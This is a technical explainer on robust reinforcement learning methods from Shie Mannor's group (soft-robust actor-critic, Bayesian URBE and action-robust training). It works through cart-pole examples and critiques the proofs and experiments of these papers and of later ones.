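# Shie Mannor's robust deep reinforcement learning: soft-robust, Bayesian and action-robust methods

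## Robust Markov decision processes and why they were hard to combine with neural networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Most agents learn in a simulator or from one machine in one condition, and what they learn can fail when a robot is a little heavier or a road a little wetter than in training. Robust reinforcement learning studies how to train agents that keep working despite such differences.

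Mannor, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the Technion in Haifa, studies decision-making in uncertain environments. Mannor and co-authors published three methods for training robust neural-network agents. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) optimised for an average of possible models. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) added an exploration bonus to worst-case values. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) trained against an adversary that alters the agent's actions.

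### A pole on a cart

Cart-pole, a standard test problem in the field, has a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for each time step the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. An agent might train with a half-metre pole and then have to balance a longer one.

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition model. A state here consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Pole length affects the transition model because the same push tips a long pole differently from a short one. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its return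 is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1.

Many methods find a good policy using Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. When the agent takes that action, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it can form a newer estimate of Q(s, a), r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), called the target. The temporal difference (TD) error is the target minus the old estimate, and learning reduces this error.

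A table can hold the Q-values when there are few states, but cart-pole has a continuum of states. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013 for Atari games, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs one value for each action. DQN works for a short list of actions. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions, such as the exact amount of force. It is an actor-critic method, in which a critic network estimates Q-values and an actor network produces the action. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated Q-values.

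### The worst model in the set

A DQN that trains on the half-metre pole learns Q-values for that pole only. Its transition model is the nominal model. A robust MDP replaces this single model with an uncertainty set 𝒫, the collection of transition models that the designer considers possible, and judges each policy π by its return R under the worst of them:

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) )

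Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (November 2026) still define the problem this way. They describe it as a game in which the agent picks a policy, then an adversary, often called Nature, picks the model.

The game is intractable for arbitrary uncertainty sets. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that nobody expects an algorithm to solve every large instance in reasonable time. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, constructs a case in which finding the worst model would also determine whether a network of points has a round trip that visits each point exactly once, a classic hard problem. The difficulty comes from constraints that link states. If one unknown number governs the transitions out of many states, the value that hurts the agent most in one state may help it in another, so the worst model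 can't be found by treating each state separately.

Rectangularity cuts these ties. It is the assumption that the adversary can choose the worst transitions separately for each state, or for each state and action. The agent's own choices already have this form, since its action in one state places no restriction on its action in another, and that is a large part of why ordinary MDPs are easy. Once the adversary has the same freedom, its problem becomes an MDP too, one in which the "actions" are transition probabilities. With a separate choice for each state and action, the optimal values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

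Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over next actions a′. One can start from any guess for Q and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, at most about half a percent of the initial error remains after fifty rounds.

### Threats that cannot all come true

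Rectangularity often makes the policies conservative, so they give up much reward in likely conditions to guard against unlikely ones. Derman and colleagues explain why in their Bayesian paper, using the example of a chess player who has some idea of how an opponent might play and wants to guard against the worst of those possibilities. Under rectangularity, the player assumes the worst in every board position independently. Many of those positions cannot occur in the same game, so the player gives up good moves to guard against a combination of threats that no opponent could carry out.

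Cart-pole has the same problem. A real pole has one length, which determines the physics in every state, so a set with one model per length is not rectangular. An algorithm that picks the worst length separately in each state prepares the agent for a pole that keeps changing to whatever length is worst at that moment. The resulting worst-case value is still a valid lower bound on how well the policy will do with any fixed pole in the set, but it may be very low.

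Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) had raised this objection years earlier in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, pointing out that the standard model has all parameters go wrong at once, "an event that rarely happens in practice". They capped the number of states that may depart from the nominal model. If each of 100 states deviates independently with a probability of 1 percent, their formula shows at least a 95 percent chance that no more than four do, whereas a rectangular set makes the agent prepare for all 100. The cap makes the problem NP-hard again when Nature fixes the deviations in advance, but the problem remains tractable when deviations unfold over time and the agent sees them afterwards.

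Derman and colleagues also attribute conservatism to the uncertainty sets, which are hard to construct and often too large. A larger set can make the policy more conservative because adding a model can lower the worst-case return but cannot raise it.

### The robust TD error

To learn robust values from experience, one puts the minimum into the TD error:

δ = r + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

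Suppose a push earns a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. The pole then either steadies, in a state worth 10, or falls, in a state worth 0. In one model the pole steadies with probability 0.9, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 9.1. In the other the probability is 0.6, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 6.4. The robust target is the smaller of the two, 6.4.

If the current estimate is 8, an agent that trains on the first model has a TD error of +1.1 and raises the estimate, while a robust agent has an error of −1.6 and lowers it. If the opposite push is worth 7 under both models, the ordinary agent prefers the risky push and the robust agent prefers the safe one. Whether the robust agent's caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the second model is, and the worst-case criterion does not include that probability.

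### What stood in the way of neural networks

Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was unclear how to obtain the uncertainty sets, and whether and how the existing theory extended to neural networks, even though replacing one target with another looks like a small change to a DQN.

When a problem has few states and a log of past transitions is available, designers can build the uncertainty set by estimating each transition probability from counts and putting a confidence interval around it. If the set contains the true model with 95 percent probability, the policy performs at least as well as its computed worst case with at least that probability. In a continuous problem, the agent hardly ever visits the same state twice, so designers have no counts to use and instead guess ranges for physical quantities. For the same toy problem, Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor (2017), in *Deep Robust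 Kalman Filter*, allowed pole lengths of 0.2 to 1.4 metres, while Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, allowed 0.5 to 5 metres.

The minimum over candidate models is also hard to compute. An ordinary DQN needs no transition model because it computes its target from the one next state it observes after acting. The robust target also depends on next states that did not occur. Each update requires the next state that the same push in the same state would have produced under each candidate model, so Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor had the agent store the set of possible next states with each experience. In practice this requires a simulator that the designer can set to any pole length. Checking five lengths takes little computation, but a dozen uncertain parameters, each with its own range, give far too many combinations to try at every step.

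The proofs were also a problem, because the error-shrinking argument for the robust Bellman equation assumes that values are stored in a table. With an approximator, the new values have to be fitted after each update to a form that it can represent, and the fitting can enlarge errors faster than the update shrinks them. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, noted that even without robustness, the standard algorithms of this type were known to converge only with linear approximation. They gave robust versions of the linear methods and of a gradient method for smooth nonlinear functions. The gradient method minimises a different loss function from the DQN's, so its guarantee does not apply to the DQN.

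### Attempts up to early 2018

Mannor's group began with the linear case. In *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013) represented the value of a state as a weighted sum of features and proved that their robust evaluation of a fixed policy converges. The proof relies on the strong assumption that, for every transition, the discount factor γ times its probability under any candidate model is below its probability under the model that generated the data, by a fixed margin.

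In the worked example, covering both candidate models would require data in which the good outcome has a probability above 0.81 and the bad one a probability above 0.36, which is impossible because these add up to more than 1. But the assumption exempts transitions that end the episode, so if the fall ends it, only the 0.81 requirement remains, and data from the first model meets it. Tamar and colleagues conceded that the condition "may appear quite restrictive" and showed that the iteration may diverge if the condition fails in even one state.

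Their test problem was when to exercise an American put option, which is a right to sell an asset at a set price up to some date. It fit the exemption because the holder decides at each moment only whether to exercise and stop or to wait. The algorithm estimated the chance of a price rise from simulated histories and used the confidence interval as the uncertainty set. Over 200 repetitions, the robust policy earned more than the ordinary one in the bad outcomes and less in the good ones, as expected of a worst-case criterion.

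Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor extended the robust target to neural networks by using it in a DQN. In each training episode they sampled five values for the pole length and five for the cart's mass, which could be anywhere from 0.1 to 7 kilograms. A standard variant of DQN did well at the nominal values, half a metre and 1.5 kilograms, and badly towards the extremes. The robust DQN performed well over a wider range. A further version, which also tracked uncertainty about the network's weights with a Kalman filter (a classical method for updating estimates from noisy observations), was the most robust. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor proved which loss each update of the filter version minimises under Gaussian assumptions, but not that the updates converge to a robust optimal policy.

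Mankowitz and colleagues studied options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps before the agent chooses again. To their surprise, an agent with coarse linear features, trained on a half-metre pole without any robust method, balanced every longer pole they tried, up to 5 metres. Its options split the state space into two large regions, "push left" and "push right", and a change in pole length seldom moved the system into the wrong region.

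Deep networks were not robust by default. A single network learned both cart-pole and a two-link swinging arm, but its scores dropped as the pole length and arm mass moved away from their training values, severely in cart-pole. When trained with the robust TD error, which uses the worst of five sampled models at each update, the network solved both tasks across the tested range. This is decent evidence that deep agents need explicit robustness, at least on toy problems. It is weaker evidence that they can handle unforeseen conditions, because the training models were sampled from the same range of pole lengths used in testing, 0.5 to 5 metres. The paper includes a convergence theorem, but it does not extend to the deep network, and Derman and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that it covers only the actor's updates.

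Other groups got robust behaviour out of deep networks without solving a robust MDP. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) treated modelling errors as extra forces on the agent's body and trained a second agent to apply them where they would most reduce the first agent's performance. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the simulator's physics at random during training. Their robot arm learned entirely in simulation to push an object to a target, then did so reliably on the real machine, which is a harder test than any cart-pole experiment. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that both approaches seemed to work well in practice, but objected that they need control of a simulator and lack guarantees. The lack of guarantees has practical consequences for adversarial training.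 According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the agent it trains, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training.

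## Soft-robust actor-critic, which optimises for an average of possible models

The worst-case criterion ignores how likely each model is. Derman and colleagues brought likelihood back in a method they presented at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The designer gives each model P in the uncertainty set a weight ω(P), with the weights summing to 1, and the agent maximises the weighted average of its returns:

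J̄(π) = Σ ω(P) · J_P(π)

Here J_P(π) is the long-run average reward per step under policy π and model P. It replaces the discounted sum used so far. Putting more weight on pessimistic models makes the agent more cautious, and putting all the weight on the nominal model gives an ordinary agent.

In the cart-pole example, equal weights average the two models' probabilities of steadying, 0.9 and 0.6, to 0.75. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0) = 7.75, halfway between the ordinary 9.1 and the robust 6.4. If the current estimate is 8, the TD error is −0.25. The safe push in the opposite direction is worth 7, so the soft-robust agent still prefers the risky push. It would switch only if the second model had more than about 78 percent of the weight.

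### The gradient and the algorithm

The actor adjusts its policy parameters θ in the direction that increases J̄. Derman and colleagues derived this direction:

∇J̄(π) = Σ d̄(s) Σ ∇π(s, a) · Q̄(s, a)

The first sum is over states and the second over actions. π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and d̄(s) is the long-run share of time the agent would spend in s under the average model. Q̄(s, a) is the total amount by which future rewards exceed their long-run average after taking a in s, averaged over the models. The formula is the standard policy gradient with the average model in place of the true one. Following it makes actions with high Q̄ more probable and gives more weight to states the agent visits frequently.

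The algorithm needs an uncertainty set, a nominal model, the weights ω and a list of features φ(s) that describe each state. The critic estimates the value of a state, V(s), as a weighted sum of these features. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The agent draws an action a from its policy, then observes a reward r and a next state from the nominal model.
2. It moves its running estimate of the average reward, Ĵ, a small step towards r.
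3. It computes the soft-robust TD error, δ = r − Ĵ + Σ p̄(s′) · V(s′) − V(s), where p̄ gives the next-state probabilities in the average model.
4. The critic adds δ · φ(s), times a step size, to its feature weights.
5. The actor adds δ · ∇log π(s, a), times a smaller step size, to θ.

If δ is positive, the action turned out better than expected and step 5 makes it more probable.

Steps 1 and 3 use different models. The agent visits states at the frequencies given by the nominal model, but the gradient formula weights them by their frequencies in the average model. The estimate Ĵ has the same problem. It averages rewards from the nominal model and so converges to the nominal average reward, whereas the convergence proof takes the limit to be the average reward in the average model. Drawing a new model from ω at every step would produce the right samples, but Derman and colleagues trained their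 agents on the nominal model.

### What the convergence theorem requires

The proof applies a 2009 theorem by Bhatnagar and co-authors about ordinary actor-critic methods. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that under every model and policy the agent can reach every state from every other and does not move through states in a fixed cycle. The policy must vary smoothly with θ, and θ must stay bounded. The critic must be linear, with no redundant features and no combination of features that equals a constant. Both step sizes must shrink towards zero, and the actor's must shrink faster so that the critic's estimates can track the changing policy.

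The last condition concerns bias in the gradient, which arises because a linear critic usually can't represent the true values exactly. The theorem states that for any tolerance ε, if this bias is small enough, θ converges with probability 1 to within ε of a local maximum of J̄. It doesn't show how to calculate how small the bias must be, and a local maximum may be far worse than the best policy.

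None of this covers the neural-network versions. The theorem doesn't even apply to the linear experiment, because Derman and colleagues used constant learning rates, which they found worked well in practice.

### Startup or teaching

The linear experiment was a one-step problem in which the agent chooses between founding a startup, teaching and an intermediate strategy. All three succeed with the same unknown probability. The uncertainty set contained five values for it, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, with 0.8 as the nominal one. The first set of weights put 47 percent on the value 0.1, which gives an average success probability of 0.368. The expected rewards follow from the payoffs in the paper's appendix:

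| Action | Reward for success / failure | Nominal model (0.8) | Average model (0.368) | Worst model (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 100,000 / −100,000 | 60,000 | −26,400 | −80,000 |
| Intermediate | 5,000 / −100 | 3,980 | 1,777 | 410 |
| Teaching | 2,000 / 0 | 1,600 | 736 | 200 |

An ordinary agent should found the startup, and a soft-robust agent should take the intermediate option. Derman and colleagues reported results consistent with this. The ordinary agent earned the most on the nominal model but earned less than the others when success became unlikely, and the soft-robust agent balanced reward and risk best.

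They also reported that the robust agent did worse than the soft-robust one, but this doesn't follow from the printed numbers. With those numbers, exact worst-case planning also picks the intermediate option, by 410 to 200. Teaching is the best choice only if the success probability is below about 3 percent, and no model in the set has a probability that low. The gap must therefore come from how the agents learned or from settings other than the printed ones, so it isn't evidence that the worst-case criterion itself was too conservative here.

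### Cart-pole and pendulum

Derman and colleagues used the soft-robust target in a DQN for cart-pole. They drew five pole lengths from a normal distribution around the nominal length of 0.3, trained for 3,000 episodes on the nominal pole, and tested each agent for 600 episodes per length. The ordinary DQN did well near the nominal length and badly at the extremes, while the robust DQN was stable throughout. The soft-robust DQN beat the robust DQN near the nominal length and the ordinary DQN on longer poles.

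The weights in these tests were random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, so they did not represent anyone's beliefs about pole lengths. With a second draw, the soft-robust agent performed much like the robust one. Derman and colleagues presented this as flexibility, but it also means that the result depends on the weights, and the method includes no guidance on choosing them.

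The pendulum task requires continuous forces to swing a pendulum upright, so Derman and colleagues used DDPG, with ten masses around a nominal mass of 2. As the mass changed, the ordinary agent's reward dropped suddenly below the robust agent's. The robust agent was steadier but solved the task less well. The soft-robust agent's sensitivity fell between the two, and it earned more than the robust agent. Because rewards varied a lot between episodes, Derman and colleagues reported each agent's best 200-episode average, although they tested for 800 episodes per mass. This makes the results hard to interpret, because it favours unstable agents by leaving out their bad stretches, and a robustness test should measure stability.

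### The average return is not the return in the average model

The whole method depends on one step in the theory, that the average return over the models equals the return in the average model. This equality does not hold for models that stay fixed.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and recovers from the bad state with probability 0.1. Two models are equally likely: in the first, the machine leaves the good state with probability 0.1, and in the second, with probability 0.9. Its long-run return per step is the share of time it spends in the good state, which is the recovery probability divided by the sum of the recovery and leaving probabilities. That gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 in the first model and 0.1/1.0 = 0.1 in the second, so the average return is 0.30. The average model leaves the good state with probability 0.5, and its return is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167.

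An agent that uses the average model would therefore swap this machine for one that gives a steady reward of 0.25 per step, and lose 0.05 per step on average. The average model can also overestimate the return. If the machine leaves the good state with probability 0.1 in both models, but returns to it with probability 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other, the average return is 0.70 and the average model gives 0.83.

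The example meets the paper's stated assumptions, including independence of the weights across states, because only one state is uncertain. The proof multiplies the probability of moving from s to s′ by the value of s′, then replaces the average of this product with the product of the averages. This replacement is valid only if the probability and the value vary independently. They do not if the agent can return to s, because the value of s′ then depends on what happens at the next visit to s.

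In the appendix, Derman and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating each visit to a state as a visit to a new state, with its own draw from the uncertainty set. If the machine's probability of leaving is redrawn at every visit, 0.167 is correct. This assumption may suit gusts of wind, but it does not suit a pole with an unknown, constant length. It also brings back a milder form of the problem with rectangularity, since the agent again prepares for a pole whose length keeps changing.

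### Lobo's alternative and its price

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) made this criticism in general form in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They called the version that redraws the model "dynamic" and noted that it takes the expectation inside the return instead of outside. In their "static" version, the model is unknown but stays the same throughout. Their objective is a weighted sum of the mean return over all the models and the mean over the worst few, such as the worst 5 percent. With no weight on the second term, it reduces to Derman and colleagues' J̄, apart from discounting.

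The static version can avoid the optimiser's curse. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose return it has overestimated, so the actual return is lower than the estimate on average. Lobo and colleagues proved that optimising the static mean removes this average shortfall, provided that the probabilities assigned to the models are correct given the data. They tested this on small random problems with five states, three actions and 100 observed transitions. Planning with the observed frequencies led to a substantial shortfall, which the dynamic version reduced slightly and the static version eliminated.

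If the model is fixed, the agent can also learn about it. Lobo and colleagues give the example of chemotherapy, where a patient's current state reveals how that patient responds to treatment. Under the dynamic assumption, that response may be different next month, so the information is useless.

However, finding the best policy for the static objective is NP-hard, even for the plain mean. Lobo and colleagues gave an exact method for small problems and an approximate one for larger problems, which again uses a rectangular robust MDP. They also bounded the difference between a policy's static and dynamic returns. The bound is small if the agent visits much the same states under every model, so the average model is a reasonable shortcut in that case.

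In a simulator of tumour growth, their approximate method beat a soft-robust neural-network agent on both mean and worst-case returns for some settings of the trade-off. This is weak evidence for the static objective, because the two agents used different learning algorithms and the winning one optimised a dynamic approximation of it.

### Later methods for uncertain transitions

The largest test of soft-robust agents came from DeepMind. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019), Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues built worst-case and soft-robust versions of a strong continuous-control algorithm and compared them on nine simulated tasks. Each uncertainty set had three equally weighted models, and the tests used three perturbations that the agents had not trained on. The soft-robust agents beat the ordinary ones on every task except Cheetah,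 but did not beat the worst-case agents.

This seems to contradict the claim that worst-case training is too conservative, though the experimental design favoured the worst-case agents. Mankowitz and colleagues always used the smallest perturbation in the set as the nominal model and tested mainly on larger ones. Still, on cart-pole and pendulum, both kinds of robust agent were competitive with the ordinary agent under nominal conditions, so caution did little harm to performance there. Both also clearly outperformed an agent trained directly in all three environments.

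Mannor's group later returned to optimising for the worst case. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023), Wang, Gadot and colleagues changed the simulator but not the learning algorithm. After each action, the simulator draws several possible next states from the nominal model and keeps one, picking a state of value v with probability proportional to e^(−v/κ). A smaller κ makes bad outcomes more likely. In the running example, with κ = 5 and many draws, the probability of steadying falls from 0.9 to about 0.55.

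The formula comes from a theorem about uncertainty sets defined by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the set contains all models within a given KL divergence of the nominal one, the worst model reweights next states in this exponential way. The designer no longer has to list candidate pole lengths, but the simulator must be able to sample next states repeatedly from the same state, and the nominal model must contain some randomness to reweight. Wang and colleagues tested the method with four learning algorithms on cart-pole and three walking-robot tasks, and it generally lost less reward than the ordinary algorithms when conditions changed. In the running task, the robust agent received less reward under nominal conditions, so the trade-off that motivated soft-robustness remained.

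Other researchers learned from a fixed dataset instead of a simulator. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimated the nominal model with a generative neural network and trained soft actor-critic against the worst model within a KL limit. ("Soft" here refers to a bonus for random behaviour, not to soft-robustness.) They reported up to 9.8 times the reward of the ordinary algorithm, but that figure comes from a lunar lander with 30 percent less engine power. On the simulated cheetah, the robust agent stayed above 6,300 while the ordinary one fell below 5,950. Their convergence proof assumes finitely many actions, but all five test tasks had continuous actions.

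Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, bounded the worst-case return of a policy learned from finite data. Their bounds allow continuous states and actions and a neural-network critic, whereas the 2018 theorem covered only finite problems and linear critics. The new bounds still require rectangularity and data that cover the relevant states and actions well.

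Esther Derman, the first author of the soft-robust paper, has also worked on averaging over models that stay fixed. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained 100 neural-network models on a fixed dataset and let the agent practise in them. Each practice run uses a single model from start to finish. The policy has a memory, so the agent can work out from experience which model it is in and adapt, as in the chemotherapy example.

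On 33 standard datasets, the method had the best average score on 7, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It did well on poor-quality data, where a cautious agent sticks to the mediocre actions it has seen. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets that came from decent policies but covered a narrow range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues tested each agent in the environment that had produced its data, so their results concern uncertainty from limited data and do not show how the agent would perform with a longer pole.

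## Bayesian robust reinforcement learning, which adds an exploration bonus to worst-case values

The worst-case and soft-robust agents keep the same level of caution throughout training, because the designer fixes the uncertainty set and any weights in advance. In their 2019 paper, Derman and colleagues wanted an agent that still guards against the worst case but adjusts its caution as data arrive. They wrote one algorithm, URBE, for problems with few states and another, DQN-URBE, for neural networks. Both are named after the Uncertainty Robust Bellman Equation, a formula for how unsure the agent should be about its worst-case values.

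### An uncertainty set built from counts

URBE starts with a Dirichlet prior for each state and action. In effect, this gives every possible next state a small pretend count, and each observed transition adds 1 to the count of the state it led to. The posterior mean probability p̄(s′) is that state's share of the total. The agent then forms a posterior uncertainty set, which contains every transition model within a distance ψ of the posterior mean:

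𝒫(s, a) = { p : Σ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ψ }

Suppose steadying and falling both start with a pretend count of 1, and the risky push has steadied the pole 8 times and failed twice. The posterior mean probability of steadying is 9/12 = 0.75. With ψ = 0.3, the worst model shifts 0.15 from steadying to falling, which leaves 0.60. If the next states are still worth 10 and 0, the robust target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the agent prefers the safe push, which is worth 7. After 98 risky pushes, 88 of them successful, the mean is 0.89 and the worst case is 0.74, which raises the target to 7.66, so the agent prefers the risky push.

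The set moves with the data but does not shrink, because Derman and colleagues kept ψ fixed. Optimising it again after every change in the data raised tractability problems. In the example, if the true probability is 0.9, an agent with unlimited data would still plan for 0.75, and its target would be 7.75 instead of the correct 9.1. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russel, 2019) had used the posterior to find the smallest set around the mean that gives the required confidence, so its sets tighten as data accumulate.

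### How uncertainty adds up over steps

An agent that avoids the risky push collects no more data about it, so a few early failures could leave it too pessimistic for good. Derman and colleagues therefore added a reason to explore, which they adapted from O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*. That paper showed how to bound the posterior variance of ordinary Q-values with a recursion much like the one for the values themselves. URBE does the same for worst-case Q-values:

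w(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² · Σ p̂(s′) · π(s′, a′) · w(s′, a′)

The sum is over next states and next actions, and p̂ is the expected worst-case transition model. The local uncertainty ν(s, a) reflects how little the agent knows about this step. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Derman and colleagues proved that w is at least as large as the posterior variance if rewards are bounded and the agent never returns to a state within an episode.

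When values are stored in a table, they replaced ν with a constant divided by n, the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. If the constant is 1, and the agent has visited the current state and action 4 times and the next pair, which ends the episode, once, the bound is 1/4 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.06, and its square root is 1.03. Many older exploration bonuses add standard deviations instead, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The gap widens over longer sequences. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that in a chain of H equally uncertain rewards, the summed bonus is √H times the true uncertainty.

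For each action, the agent draws ζ from a standard normal distribution, then picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ζ · √w(s, a). Suppose the risky push has a robust value of 6.4 and a bound w of 1.06, and the agent has tried the safe push, worth 7, so often that its noise is negligible. The agent then picks the risky push about 28 percent of the time. Once it has tried the risky push a hundred times as often, the noise shrinks to a tenth and the agent almost never picks that push.

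Derman and colleagues call this a variance bonus, although the noise lowers a value as often as it raises it. The method is closer to Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a random draw from its beliefs. When the draws are separate for each action, exploration can be no better than acting at random. Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Successor Uncertainties* for a class of methods that includes the original Uncertainty Bellman Equation. If a reward requires L correct choices in a row, and the two actions in each state look equally good beforehand, the agent finds the reward with probability at most 2^−L per episode, or about one in a million for 20 steps. URBE chooses actions by the same rule, so it has the same problem.

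### Gaps in the derivation

The step to 1/n doesn't follow from the definition of ν. That definition sums, over the next states, the variance of each worst-case probability divided by its mean, then multiplies the total by the square of the largest possible return. For a draw from the Dirichlet posterior, each ratio is at most 1/n. Derman and colleagues apply this bound to the worst-case model too, arguing that the uncertainty set is closed and contains it. But a model in the set need not have the posterior mean, and they stress in Remark 4.1 that the expected worst-case model differs from the model at the centre of the set.

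Because of this difference, the bound can fail. Suppose a push steadies the pole only 20 percent of the time, so that ψ = 0.3 lowers the worst-case mean to 0.05. If the worst-case probability varies as much as the posterior does, the ratios add up to about 3.4/n after many visits, which exceeds the claimed limit of 2/n for two next states. The agent may still explore sensibly without a guaranteed upper bound, because the uncertainty still falls in proportion to 1/n and the designer tunes the constant anyway.

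The proof of the recursion also assumes that the worst-case model is independent of the next state's Q-values, although the agent needs those values to find the worst case. This assumption is harmless in the pole example because falling is worse than steadying, whatever the exact values are. It fails when the agent is unsure which next state is worst.

It is also unclear what the variance measures. O'Donoghue and colleagues consider a model drawn from the posterior, which remains random however much data the agent has. URBE builds its set around the posterior mean, which is known given the data. The worst-case Q-values for a given policy are then also known, so strictly their variance is zero. Derman and colleagues attribute the variation to the centre of the set, the policy and the sampled model, which makes sense only if further observations can still move the centre.

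### DQN-URBE

URBE has to solve a robust planning problem in every episode, which is too slow for large problems. DQN-URBE avoids this by keeping the uncertainty set fixed and finite, as robust DQN does. Only its exploration adapts to data, and it does not use the posterior uncertainty sets.

The network has two output heads. The first learns robust Q-values from the usual robust TD error. The second learns w, and its target is the local uncertainty plus γ² times its own estimate for the next state and action. Derman and colleagues kept each head's training signal from changing the other's parameters, so the shifting uncertainty estimates do not disturb the Q-values.

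Since continuous problems give no usable visit counts, the agent estimates 1/n from φ(s), the output of the network's last hidden layer:

1/n ≈ φ(s)ᵀ · Σₐ · φ(s)

The matrix Σₐ summarises the features of all the states in which the agent has taken action a. The formula gives a small value for a state with familiar features and a large value for one with unusual features. If every state had its own feature, the formula would give the ordinary count. The head, the count estimate and the action rule come from O'Donoghue and colleagues.

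Derman and colleagues list three assumptions that fail in this setting, because the agent can return to earlier states, its policy keeps changing, and the network only approximates the solution of the recursion. O'Donoghue and colleagues had said much the same of their own deep version, which they placed "firmly in the territory of heuristic". Replacing DQN's standard random exploration with their heuristic still improved scores on 51 of 57 Atari games.

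Derman and colleagues also say the bonus detects changes in how adverse the environment is. A visit count can't do this directly because it doesn't depend on what happens after the visit. The estimated uncertainty can rise only if the change leads the agent into states with unfamiliar features.

### The toy problem and the Mars rover

Derman and colleagues tested the tabular algorithm on a problem with seven states. One action gives a safe reward of 0.14. The other three lead to a reward of 1 or to nothing, and the probability of success changed during the run from 0.001 to 0.8, then 0.1, then 0.9. The robust agent, whose fixed set covered every probability, always took the safe reward. URBE earned more than an agent that used the original Uncertainty Bellman Equation. Less cautious agents have an advantage on this problem, since the risky actions would earn 0.45 per episode on average if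 the four phases were equally long.

The Mars rover has to cross a 10 by 10 grid in under 200 steps. In the nominal model, each move towards the goal has a 0.005 probability of ending the episode with a penalty. Derman and colleagues trained four agents, with 15 sampled failure probabilities as the uncertainty set. The robust DQN never reached the goal, even on the nominal model. Ordinary DQN and DQN with the original uncertainty equation did well on the nominal model, but their rewards fell the most as failures became more likely. The latter did worse than the robust DQN once the failure probability passed 0.2. DQN-URBE earned a high reward on the nominal model and was less sensitive to changes in the failure probability.

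The robust agent stays away from the goal because of its uncertainty set. The 15 failure probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the largest is about 0.94 on average. At that rate, even two moves towards the goal would both succeed only 0.4 percent of the time, so staying away is the right worst-case policy. A designer who believed failures were rare would have chosen a much narrower range, and the robust agent might then have crossed the grid.

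DQN-URBE's success is harder to explain. It trains on the same robust TD error, so with exact worst-case values it would also avoid the goal, except when its noise led it there. As the paper describes the task, every move towards the goal carries the same risk, so the agent could not have learned a safer route. Either the noise led it to the goal or its learned values were less pessimistic than the true worst case. The theory doesn't describe either effect, though both may be useful.

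### A pole that changes length during training

In cart-pole, the nominal pole length was 0.75, and the uncertainty set contained 15 lengths drawn from a normal distribution around that value. Derman and colleagues tested each agent for 200 episodes per length. DQN-URBE did best at the nominal length and on longer poles, while the robust DQN was stable but too cautious at the nominal length.

They then trained DQN-URBE and the robust DQN until both converged, changed the length to 1.25, and continued training. DQN-URBE had learned more slowly, but it recovered and reached the maximum reward. The robust DQN never returned to its earlier level. This experiment tests the paper's aim most directly, and the result suggests that continued exploration helps when the environment changes.

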